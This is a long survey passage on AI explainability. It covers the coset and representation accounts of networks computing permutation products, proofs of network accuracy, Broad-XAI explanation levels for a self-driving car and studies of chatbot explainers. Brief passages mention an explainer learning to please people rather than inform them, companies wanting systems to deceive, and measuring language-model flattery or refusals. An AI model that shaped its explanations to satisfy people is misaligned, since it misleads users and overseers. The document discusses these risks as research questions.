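The task is to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of objects. Three objects have six permutations. One leaves everything in place, three swap a pair, and two move every object round in a cycle. Applying permutation b and then permutation a always gives one of the six, written ab. A group is a set with a rule like this for combining elements. The rule must be associative, which means that (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it.

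A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each swap is a reflection of the triangle and each cycle is a rotation, so 2×2 matrices can describe them all. This is called the standard representation, and it is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller ones. The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 here for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a cycle. The identity has the largest trace in every representation.

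Cosets are equal-sized blocks of a group. They come from a subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one. For example, two of the permutations of 1, 2 and 3 send 1 to 1, and these two form a subgroup. Applying the same further permutation after each of them gives another block of two. The whole group divides into three such blocks: the permutations that send 1 to 1, those that send 1 to 2, and those that send 1 to 3. Applying the further permutation first instead gives blocks whose permutations agree on which number they send to 1.

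### One computation, two descriptions

Parity shows how both ideas can describe the same computation. A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd otherwise. The even permutations form a subgroup whose two cosets are the even permutations and the odd permutations. Parity also gives a representation with 1×1 matrices, where s(a) is 1 if a is even and −1 if a is odd.

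Two neurons can compute the parity of ab. Each applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| a | b | ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) | ReLU(s(b) − s(a)) | 1 minus both | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | 1 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | 0 | 2 | −1 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | Even |

The fifth column always equals s(a) × s(b), so the neurons multiply two 1×1 matrices. They also check whether a and b are in the same coset. Both descriptions are correct. The two teams both found parity neurons but disagreed about the rest of the network, because parity only narrows the 120 permutations of five objects to 60.

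### The account based on representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, wanted to know whether different networks learn the same solution to a task. Their main network receives two permutations of five objects and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers c:

score(c) = bias(c) + Σ uᵢ(c) × ReLU[lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b)]

The sum runs over 128 neurons. Each neuron i has a learned number lᵢ for every possible left input, rᵢ for every right input and uᵢ for every answer.

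They proposed that the network carries out three steps:

1. It converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. This equals the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

Their evidence came from every stage of the network. The traces for parity and for the standard representation, which has 4×4 matrices for five objects, explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The input numbers varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent ways, one for parity and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix. Of the neurons, 119 dealt only with the standard representation, seven only with parity, and two were inactive. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' activity. Removing the standard ρ(ab) from that activity raised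 the network's loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 produced by giving every answer an equal chance. Removing the parts for ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference.

They found similar patterns in seven groups and two network designs, although networks that differed only in their random seed often used different representations. But they did not show how neurons that only add and apply a ReLU could multiply 4×4 matrices. They also left about 12% of the variation in the standard neurons unexplained, which they suspected was a by-product of the multiplication.

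### The account based on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for permutations of five and six objects but concluded that each neuron tests one fact about the answer.

Suppose a and b are permutations of three objects, and a neuron tests whether ab sends 1 to 3. The product ab does this if b sends 1 to some object k and a sends k to 3. Give objects 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2. Let l(a) be the value of the object that a sends to 3, and let r(b) be minus the value of the object to which b sends 1. Then l(a) + r(b) is zero exactly when ab sends 1 to 3, and l(a) and r(b) each depend only on the coset of their input.

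If the neuron fires, the permutation ab certainly doesn't send 1 to 3, and the output weights can favour the other answers. The ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so the network also needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Testing every pair of start and destination is enough to identify the permutation, which takes nine tests for three objects or 25 for five.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, and searched all the subgroups for the one that best fitted each neuron. For the vast majority of neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. When they removed the neurons that did not fit, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects.

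Apart from parity, they found no sign that the network stored matrices or multiplied them. They proposed that the output scores match the traces because the network counts how many cosets ab and c share. With three objects, this count is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, and it is always one more than the standard trace of abc⁻¹. Both accounts therefore predict much the same output scores, so the first team's match could not show which was right.

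### Interventions that could not tell the accounts apart

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by altering the networks in ways that should have predictable effects if it is right. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity, so these networks can't be using the coset method.

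| Change to the network | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right input numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both groups. Stander and colleagues had given particular weight to the absolute-value change because it reduced the loss, an effect the representation account did not predict. It also reduced the loss modulo 53. The interventions could have disproved the coset account, but the fact that they didn't was only weak evidence for it.

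### The structure behind both accounts

Wu and colleagues examined which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses and found what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of points that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For three objects, the corners of the triangle form a ρ-set because every reflection or rotation moves corners onto corners. For five objects, the simplest ρ-set for the standard representation has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

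The values 2, 0 and −2 in the coset example are the horizontal positions of the corners of a triangle standing on its base. A corner's horizontal position after a reflection or rotation is a weighted sum of the entries of the 2×2 matrix, which is why the neurons seemed to store matrices. It also depends only on where the corner lands, so it is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input numbers come from a ρ-set in this way exactly when they have both properties, and that one property alone isn't enough.

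They also worked out how the neurons combine. Apart from scaling, each circuit computes

score(c) = −Σ pᵀρ(c)q × ReLU[pᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)q]

where p and q run over all pairs of points in the ρ-set and v is one fixed direction, such as the horizontal. The ReLU term is zero whenever ab moves q to p. The output weight, −pᵀρ(c)q, is lowest for answers c that move q to p, so a neuron that fires counts most heavily against the answers it has ruled out. No neuron has to multiply two matrices.

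For three objects and a suitable scale, the nine terms give the right answer a score of 4 and the wrong answers 1, 1, −2, −2 and −2. These scores are the same for any a and b, as long as the network has a neuron for every pair of points and these neurons all use the same v. The scores correlate well but not perfectly with the traces, which may account for some of the variation that the traces did not explain for five objects.

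The ρ-sets also solved a puzzle from the earlier work. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another representation with 4×4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for that other representation has ten points, compared with five for the standard one, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues then tested how complete each explanation was by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Their program works in four steps:

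1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

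A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only a low one, because the idealised network it produces is unlike the real one. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would also establish its accuracy, but without any understanding of how it works, so an explanation should make the proof faster. The ρ-set explanation does, because the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

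They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, and all were fully accurate. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but the guarantee was 0% for roughly half. On inspection, 45 networks did not fit the explanation, either because v varied between neurons or because some pairs of points were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

The proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, but the explanation could still be true. It does not specify which of many possible input and output numbers a neuron uses, and the proof has to assume the worst case for anything unspecified. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They could not build a proof from the representation account because it did not specify how the ReLUs did the multiplication.

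All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had noticed, so the combined explanation is more precise but covers fewer networks. It did worse on some other groups, such as the even permutations of five objects, where 78% of the networks did not fit. The guarantees also cover only accuracy. Attempts to prove a useful limit on the loss, which reflects how confident a network is, failed.

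### What the reviewers could see

Both earlier papers passed peer review at ICML, a year apart. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that each looked credible, and say that differences in method made them hard to compare.

Stander and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to the conflict and had discussed the work with Chughtai. They also thanked Nanda, a co-author of the paper they were criticising, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". But finding the cause of the conflict required analysing the weights again and discovering a structure that neither team had described. Reviewers rarely do that much new research, and each paper's evidence fit its own conclusion.

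The two teams had also removed different things in their tests. Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activity that belonged to one representation, while Stander and colleagues removed whole neurons, chosen by how well they fitted cosets. Almost every useful neuron fits both descriptions, so each test supported the account of the team that ran it.

The two studies also used different measures. Chughtai and colleagues mostly reported loss, while Stander and colleagues reported accuracy when they removed neurons. Taking parity out of the output scores raised the loss about 250-fold, to 0.0006, which makes parity look important. But the loss is at least 0.69 on any pair the network gets wrong, so an average of 0.0006 means that the network was still right more than 99.9% of the time, and parity looks almost irrelevant when measured by accuracy. Lan and colleagues warn that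 the choice of measure can also change which parts seem important in activation patching, and they propose that review continue after publication.

### When several explanations fit

The two accounts turned out to be compatible, but this won't always happen. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations of one network that contradict each other and still pass the usual tests. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

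One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. (The parity of ab is an XOR, since ab is odd when exactly one of a and b is odd.) The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered. They followed the two main strategies in the field:

- **Find the circuit, then interpret it.** They tested every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself. Many did so without error. For any one of these circuits, several assignments of logical steps to neurons also fitted perfectly.
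- **Choose an algorithm, then find it in the network.** They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed every time, each in several places.

Explanations that contradict each other can therefore all pass causal tests perfectly. A researcher who finds one perfect circuit and stops has no reason to think it is the only one. This result comes from very small networks because researchers can't list every candidate in large ones. We therefore can't infer from it how often the problem affects language models.

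Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be enough for that purpose, but understanding what the network is doing requires stricter criteria or several different kinds of test. Wu and colleagues' proofs are one such test, though they measure how much of a network's accuracy an explanation accounts for, and two incompatible explanations might both score well.

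### From small networks to large ones

The two explanations could be reconciled largely because so much was already known about the networks and the group. The networks had one hidden layer and 128 neurons, and researchers could run them on every possible input and knew every right answer. Mathematicians had already listed the group's seven irreducible representations and 156 subgroups, so both teams could search complete lists of candidates. He, Wang and colleagues use the same mathematics in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* to show that an idealised form of training increases an energy function defined by the group's representations. Even with these advantages, Stander and colleagues found the project quite challenging, and about half of Wu and colleagues' networks remain only partly understood.

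Large language models offer almost none of this. Nobody can list all their possible inputs or the concepts they might use, and many of their tasks have no single right answer, so there may be no accuracy to guarantee. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

The modulo 53 check is easier to apply elsewhere because it requires only a model for which the proposed explanation cannot be true. If that model passes the same tests, the tests provide little support for the explanation.

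## Broad-XAI and the attempt to explain a whole agent

A complete explanation of one neural network would still leave much of a self-driving car unexplained. The car may use one component to recognise objects, another to predict what pedestrians will do and another to choose a route, and its behaviour depends on all of them. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) call most XAI methods "narrow" because they explain one decision from one input. They find this understandable because most AI systems perform a single task. A network that classifies photographs has no goals to report, so showing which part of the photograph mattered is enough. A car that shares the road with people needs what they call Broad-XAI, which combines explanations of several components into a coherent account of its behaviour.

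### Levels of explanation

Dazeley and colleagues sort explanations into levels, an approach adapted from the study of animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a snake may simply be reacting. If it moves towards a patch of bright colour because it wants fruit, an explanation has to mention that desire. If it sees a zookeeper with a bucket and expects a meal, the explanation may also have to mention what the monkey thinks the keeper intends.

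The main example is a car that doesn't give way to a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. When someone asks why, the answer differs at each level.

| Level | What it explains | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (reactive) | The agent's reaction to what it perceives at that moment | The car detected a pedestrian with a bicycle approaching |
| First-order (disposition) | The goals, beliefs or other internal states behind the decision | It was staying in the right-hand lane because its exit was close |
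| Second-order (social) | The agent's beliefs about what others think or intend | It predicted that the pedestrian would give way |
| Nth-order (cultural) | What the agent thinks others expect of it | It had the right of way, so it assumed the pedestrian expected it to continue |
| Meta (reflective) | How the system produced or chose the explanation | It shows how it arrived at the prediction about the pedestrian, and why it mentioned that prediction |

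A second-order, or social, explanation has to show how the car's prediction about the pedestrian changed what the car did. A saliency map might show that the car relied on the pedestrian's posture to predict that she would stop, but Dazeley and colleagues class this as a zero-order explanation because it only explains how one component interpreted its input.

The cultural level is there because a car that always gave way to everyone might never get anywhere, and other drivers wouldn't know what to expect from it. Expectations also vary by place. Two people walking towards each other tend to step left in Australia and right in the United States.

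Dazeley and colleagues added meta-explanation because they worry about whether people can trust the other levels of explanation. An agent that learns which explanations satisfy people may learn to please them instead of informing them. A company may want its system to deceive people, and even an honest simplification can mislead by leaving something out. Dazeley and colleagues expect a meta-explanation to be accurate because it only describes how an explanation was produced, and the agent gets no reward for making it satisfying. That removes one source of error, but a meta-explanation is still an explanation and must be tested for faithfulness.

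### Answering one question at a time

The simplest way to combine the levels is to put all the answers into one long sentence. Dazeley and colleagues wrote such a sentence for the car and rejected it, because it lists many causes that may not matter to the person asking. They propose a conversation instead, in which the system repeats three steps:

1. It interprets the question, using a model of what the person already understands.
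2. It checks the question's assumptions. "Why didn't the car give way to the pedestrian?" assumes that the car detected one. If it didn't, the system goes straight to a zero-order answer.
3. Otherwise, it answers from the highest level that played a part in the decision and that it has not yet explained.

Follow-up questions lead to lower levels until the person has nothing more to ask, a state that Dazeley and colleagues call quiescence. This keeps each answer short, but the order doesn't suit everyone. The first answer about the car would be that it had the right of way, which sounds like a defence, while an accident investigator would probably want to start with what the sensors detected. Quiescence also measures acceptance, and people may stop asking because they have accepted a false explanation. Designing the conversation to reach quiescence therefore brings back the risk of pleasing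 people instead of informing them.

The accident behind the example, in which a supervised Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, shows another gap. Dazeley and colleagues don't claim to explain the accident, but they cite the preliminary findings of US investigators. The system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but this had been disabled to avoid erratic driving. None of the answers in the table mentions this setting. Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be an ordinary fault or a wrong setting, but their levels have no obvious place for either.

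### Why so much research is zero-order

Dazeley and colleagues conclude that the great majority of XAI research is at the lowest level. They based this on their reading of the literature, which they sorted into 15 research fields, marking the levels each one covers. Interpretable machine learning is zero-order, "goal-driven XAI" is first-order, and "emotion-aware XAI" covers the first and second orders. They didn't count the papers in each field, so "majority" is a judgement, though it fits the survey counts in which most methods explained single predictions. They also proposed six of the 15 fields themselves as future directions, and the papers they list under those names had appeared under more general headings.

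The conclusion partly follows from the definitions. A model that only classifies has no changing goals and no beliefs about other people, so Dazeley and colleagues hold that explanations of it can only be zero-order, the lowest level. Attribution scores for Alice's refusal would stay at that level however accurate they were. The result may therefore reflect the kinds of AI system researchers were studying as much as a neglect of the higher levels.

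Some explanatory tasks have no clear place in the scheme. Data attribution might show that a batch of old defaults shaped the bank's model, but those loans are neither something the model perceives when it processes Alice's application nor one of its goals. "Broad" here means covering an agent's components, not every kind of explanation. Broad-XAI also doesn't settle conflicts within a level. If two attribution methods give different answers about what the car's vision component relied on, the system still has to choose what to report.

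### The Causal XRL Framework

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) turned the levels into a more detailed plan, the Causal Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL) Framework. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and then receives a new state and sometimes a reward. Over many trials, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions to maximize long-term reward.

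They built on reinforcement learning for two main reasons. First, an agent's action helps bring about the next state, so a record of its steps already contains a sequence of causes, whereas a classifier handles each case separately. Second, the reward gives the agent something like a goal, and extended versions of reinforcement learning can balance several objectives or switch between them. An explanation can then include which objective the agent was pursuing and why.

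The structure comes from a model by Böhm and Pfister of how ordinary people explain behaviour. Someone with scratched hands might say that they are clumsy, tripped, were afraid of getting hurt, tried to break their fall and put out a hand. They might also just say "I tripped" and let the listener fill in the rest. The Causal XRL Framework adapts this model to an AI agent, with seven parts. In the case of the car, they might be:

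1. **Perception:** the car detects the pedestrian and a sign for its exit.
2. **Expectation:** traffic law gives it the right of way, and other road users expect it to keep moving.
3. **Disposition:** its current priorities favour reaching the exit.
4. **Goal:** it aims to stay in the right-hand lane.
5. **Action:** it keeps its speed.
6. **Event:** the pedestrian keeps walking, which the car doesn't control.
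7. **Outcome:** the car hits the pedestrian.

Perception and expectation influence the agent's disposition, which influences its goal, and the goal leads to an action. The action and events both contribute to the outcome. An event can also change the disposition and, through it, the goal. A system built on the framework could describe the whole path or only the part that answers the question.

Most existing research fitted a much simpler version, in which perception leads directly to action and action to outcome. In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues reviewed what was available for each part.

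| Part | Level | Explanation methods for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Zero-order | Many, mostly borrowed from other XAI research, such as saliency maps |
| Action | Zero-order | Many, such as estimates of each action's chance of success |
| Goal | First-order | A few early attempts to explain trade-offs between objectives |
| Disposition | First-order | None |
| Event | Second-order | None, though some existed for planning systems |
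| Expectation | Nth-order | None, though some related work existed elsewhere |

One of the more promising techniques, reward decomposition, keeps a separate score for each kind of reward. Suppose the car estimates that continuing will earn 8 points for speed and 1 for safety, and that braking will earn 3 for speed and 5 for safety. The totals are 9 and 8, so it continues. A user who saw just the totals would learn only that continuing was slightly better. The separate scores show that the car gave up 4 points of safety for 5 of speed, which an engineer may decide is a bad trade.

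The missing parts are harder to explain, partly because many agents have nothing that corresponds to them. Dazeley and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning without a model of the environment essentially learns a habit rather than a goal. It strengthens whatever actions tended to bring reward. Saying that a car trained this way stayed in its lane "to reach the exit" may describe the designer's goal, which the car might not represent at all. A framework based on how people explain each other's behaviour is likely to produce plausible explanations, but researchers would still have to check that the agent has the goals and dispositions those explanations mention. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly warns against substituting ad hoc rationalisations for explanations, and says it is not enough for people to believe that an explanation is useful.

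The best evidence for combining explanations comes from a study by Anderson that Dazeley and colleagues describe. Among its 124 participants, none of whom had expertise in AI, those who saw explanations of both an agent's perceptions and its actions understood its behaviour better than those who saw one kind or neither. But the combination also required disproportionately more mental effort, which supports giving explanations one at a time. Both kinds of explanation were zero-order, so the study didn't test the higher levels.

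### What researchers have built since

In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues knew of no attempt to build the whole framework for reinforcement learning. The closest system they found elsewhere, by Neerincx and colleagues, covered the lowest two levels and explained perceptions separately from goals and emotions. Other researchers have since cited Dazeley and colleagues' levels paper at least 108 times, though some of those citations may be only passing mentions.

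Research on explaining reinforcement learning has grown. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. But *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) found that most methods explained only the current decision, not the whole decision-making process. The 2022 survey that warned about rationalisations found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers it reviewed.

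*BXRL* (2026) proposes a different way to go beyond single decisions. Researchers would define a numerical measure of a behaviour, meaning a pattern across many decisions, and then explain why the agent scores as it does. The measure could be how often the car fails to slow down near pedestrians, or how often a language model refuses requests or flatters the user. A claim about such a measure is easier to test than a claim about the agent's beliefs, because anyone can recompute the measure. But *BXRL* only formulates the problem and leaves the methods to future work.

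Frameworks with levels have also become more common, but their levels measure different things. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), a higher level means more interaction, and Level 4 is a full conversation. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) has four levels, set by how much detail a robot gives and whether it justifies its actions. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) has algorithmic, human-centred and social levels. Its social level means that people without expertise can understand the explanation, whereas Dazeley and colleagues use "social" for explanations that cover what the agent believes about others. A plain-language account of Alice's credit score would therefore be social in Bello and colleagues' framework but zero-order in Dazeley and colleagues' framework.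 These frameworks aim to bring explanation research together, but comparing them requires translating their terms.

### An objection from communication theory

In *Mind the Gap!*, Keenan and Sokol (2023) question whether a machine can take part in the conversation that Broad-XAI requires. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who divided communication into information, utterance and understanding. An explainer can select information about a model and put it into words or pictures. Understanding occurs only when the recipient separates what the explainer conveyed from how it conveyed it and makes sense of the result. In their view, computers don't understand the information they process and don't know what they don't know, so an explainer can only simulate communication, and its designers have to anticipate how the exchange might continue.

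On this account, making an agent respond to signs of confusion is still technical design and doesn't make it a partner in the conversation. But Keenan and Sokol also say that Broad-XAI complements their own theory, which they think could structure Broad-XAI's cultural level.

The argument matters less in practice than it may seem, because a system that understands nothing can still accurately tell a passenger why the car braked. Language models have also weakened the point about anticipation, since they can answer questions that designers did not foresee. But a fluent reply is still no evidence that the system has noticed a misunderstanding.

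Keenan and Sokol make the more useful point that the explanation people need depends on the setting. Doctors rarely ask how a blood-testing machine works, because the manufacturer, a certifying body and a technician have taken responsibility for its reliability. A court may need reasons that a patient would never ask for. If so, one person's quiescence is a poor sign that an explanation is good enough, since the passenger may be satisfied long before the insurer or the investigator is.

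### Language models as explainers

The idea of explanation as conversation is older than today's chatbots. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed models of explanation from the social sciences and noted that the questions and answers need not be verbal. A user could ask by selecting part of a picture, and the system could answer by changing the picture. Early XAI dialogue systems used text but relied on templates. One by Slack and colleagues answered questions about models that predict diabetes, rearrest and loan default, but only the kinds its designers had foreseen.

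A language model can handle a much wider range of questions, but it may invent the answers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which the language model interprets the question, calls a separate explanation method for the evidence, and puts the result into words. If Alice asks what she could have done differently, the language model might call a counterfactual method, and if she asks which facts counted most, it might call SHAP.

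This design reduces the risk of invented scores, but the language model can still choose an unsuitable method or overstate the result. People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Alice might hear that her credit score counted most and conclude that improving it would get her the loan, which SHAP doesn't show. *Explanation Navigator* is mainly about such misreadings. It used interviews to find out how they arise, then had the interviewees use the conversational system to correct them, with any failures guiding its redesign.

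In Bello and colleagues' process, an explanation method and expert knowledge supply the content, users help refine it, and the language model finally rewrites the result for people without technical knowledge. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) objects to treating conversation mainly as a way to deliver explanations, because tone, timing and the way a system repairs misunderstandings also affect what people take from them. That seems plausible, and it means that rewording an explanation can change what people understand. A language model could turn the same SHAP scores into "Your credit score was the reason" or "one method ranks your credit score first", and only the second is accurate.

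### A test with 60 people

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot helps people understand explanations. In earlier research that the paper cites, participants thought they were chatting with an AI system, but a human expert was writing the replies. Those conversations improved understanding and trust. The new study replaced the expert with a system called EMCEE.

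EMCEE is a version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles text and images. In each of five rounds, the model wrote 2,000 practice conversations about explanations, a second model removed replies that it judged false, and the researchers trained EMCEE on the rest. The second model correctly judged 79.5% of test sentences in a dataset where half were false, so some false statements probably remained in the training data.

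The 60 participants came from a range of disciplines and had never been involved in XAI research. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 20 to talk to EMCEE, 20 to talk to the original LLaVA-1.5 and 20 to read about the explanation for 15 minutes. Each participant saw only one of four methods (LIME, GradCAM, integrated gradients or SHAP), so each combination of group and method had about five people.

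Before and after the session, participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, whose real accuracies were 56.5%, 71.6% and 84.1%. Participants saw five images on which all three classifiers gave the same answer, so only the explanations differed. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

The improvement differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007), and the EMCEE group had the highest accuracy. Its members also reported understanding the explanations better, trusting them more and being more willing to use them. Among people who saw LIME, accuracy changed little with the weaker alternatives. It fell from 36% to 32% for those who only read and rose from 36% to 44% for those who talked to the original LLaVA-1.5. Each of these groups had about five people, so the changes could easily be due to chance.

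The explanation method mattered much more than the group. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between conditions with ordinary variation among participants, gave a ratio of 43.25 for the method and 3.79 for the group. People who saw GradCAM did best. A bank that wants its staff to understand explanations might therefore gain more from a clearer method than from a chatbot, although the result could also depend on the images chosen for each method.

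Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. This was a fair way to test whether people could read the explanations, but a participant could succeed by always choosing the most sensible-looking heat map. That rule is unreliable elsewhere, since guided backpropagation can outline an object clearly even when the network's weights are random.

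The study therefore can't show whether the chatbot made people rely too much on explanations. Measuring over-reliance would require cases in which the explanation or the chatbot was wrong, and a count of how often people followed it anyway. Zhang and colleagues treated greater trust as an improvement without testing whether participants could tell when trust was unwarranted. Keenan and Sokol note that a successful explainer may increase both trust and automation bias, so a rise in trust could be good or bad.

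### Fluent answers and conflicting evidence

Each participant in the EMCEE study discussed a single method, so the study also didn't test whether a chatbot can combine several. Suppose a chatbot receives both sets of Shapley scores for the copied-feature example, 0.5 and 0 from independent draws and 0.25 and 0.25 from conditioning. If it averaged them, it would report 0.375 and 0.125, which would sound reasonable but wouldn't be a correct answer to either method's question. To explain why the scores differ, the chatbot would need to know how each calculation treated absent features, and it couldn't work that out from the scores alone.

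Combining explanations of different components is harder, because an ordinary sentence can imply causes that nobody has tested. For example, "The car continued because it predicted that the pedestrian would give way" may report the prediction correctly but be wrong about the cause. Engineers could test this in a simulator by changing the prediction to "will keep walking" and seeing whether the car brakes. If the car's emergency braking is disabled, a late change of prediction might make no difference. A user might still find the explanation satisfying, although the car would have hit the pedestrian whatever it predicted.

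## Proposals for common definitions, tests and records

Broad-XAI is a plan for combining the explanations of one agent. Under other proposals, researchers would use the same terms, apply the same tests or keep their results in the same place. Researchers could adopt one of these without the others.

### What "explanation" and "interpretation" mean

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) lists definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from 12 works and finds little agreement. Lundberg and Lee call an explanation an interpretable approximation of a complex model, while an earlier book calls it an assignment of causal responsibility. Two works define nearly the same idea, how well an observer can understand the reasons for a decision, but one calls it interpretation and the other calls it explanation.

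Palacio and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened in research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. Researchers proposed many defences without agreeing on what counted as an attack or what the attacker was allowed to know. Others soon broke many of them, and researchers in that field now try to define both explicitly.

The handbook proposes two definitions:

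- **Explanation:** the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them.
- **Interpretation:** the assignment of meaning to an explanation.

The facts have to be undisputed, such as a model's weights or gradients. For a photograph of a dog, the gradients are the facts, turning them into a heat map is the explanation, and "the model recognised the dog by its ears" is an interpretation.

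This distinction helps locate mistakes. Guided backpropagation computes its formula correctly even when a network's weights are random, so the mistake is reading the result as evidence of what the network learned. Similarly, both sides of the dispute over attention weights accepted the values but disagreed about what they meant. But Palacio and colleagues also say their definition guarantees fidelity, because an explanation applies a well-defined function to true facts. Guided backpropagation does that too, and its heat maps can still be useless for understanding the model.

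They also compare methods by their inputs, their outputs, how they work, and whether the result supports a causal interpretation. They apply this comparison to LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a network that writes a diagnosis of bladder cancer from an image and shows which region it attended to for each word. LIME and SHAP start from the model's input and prediction and produce the weights of a linear model. MDNet's explanations start from its internal activity. In their view, none of the three supports a causal interpretation.

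The comparison shows that MDNet and LIME do different jobs. It is less useful for choosing between LIME and SHAP, because their entries are nearly the same. The SHAP entry also fits both calculations that gave different scores in the copied-feature example. Sarpong and Commey's more detailed checklist would distinguish between those calculations.

### Whether new taxonomies replace old ones

By the time the handbook appeared, XAI had so many surveys that researchers had begun to review the surveys themselves. Vilone and Longo reviewed 53 in 2020, and Saeed and Omlin reviewed 58 in 2021. Many surveys have their own taxonomy for classifying methods. Merging these taxonomies can give newcomers a useful guide, but it reduces the number in use only if people stop using the old ones.

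Recent papers show little sign of agreement on definitions. Finzel (2025), in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, again begins by defining the field's terms, in several tables. Finzel calls a model interpretable if people can understand it without a separate explanation, whereas in the handbook, interpretation is something people do with an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues, in *Position*, use "XAI" only for post-hoc explanation, while Finzel uses it for readable models too. These are only a few papers, and finding out whether definitions are converging would require counting which ones people use over time.

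Finzel's main aim is to combine explanation methods, user interaction and evaluation in one framework. In one healthcare example, a system estimates how deeply a tumour has grown into the surrounding tissue. It could state the rule behind its classification in words, highlight the relevant tissue in the image and answer a doctor's follow-up questions. It could also explain the individual case and the full set of rules.

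This kind of integration is easier than reforming the field's vocabulary, because the designers need consistent terms only within one system. They still have to decide what the doctor should see if the rule and the highlighted tissue support different conclusions.

### Aims before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want better definitions, but mainly of what each method is for. Because they think the field developed methods before objectives, they set out four challenges for it:

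1. **Definitions:** what is the explanation of, who is it for, and what will they use it for?
2. **Properties:** what must be true of it? Faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough.
3. **Evaluations:** how can researchers test those properties, and whether the explanation helps?
4. **Applications:** what can people do with it, and how does the system respond?

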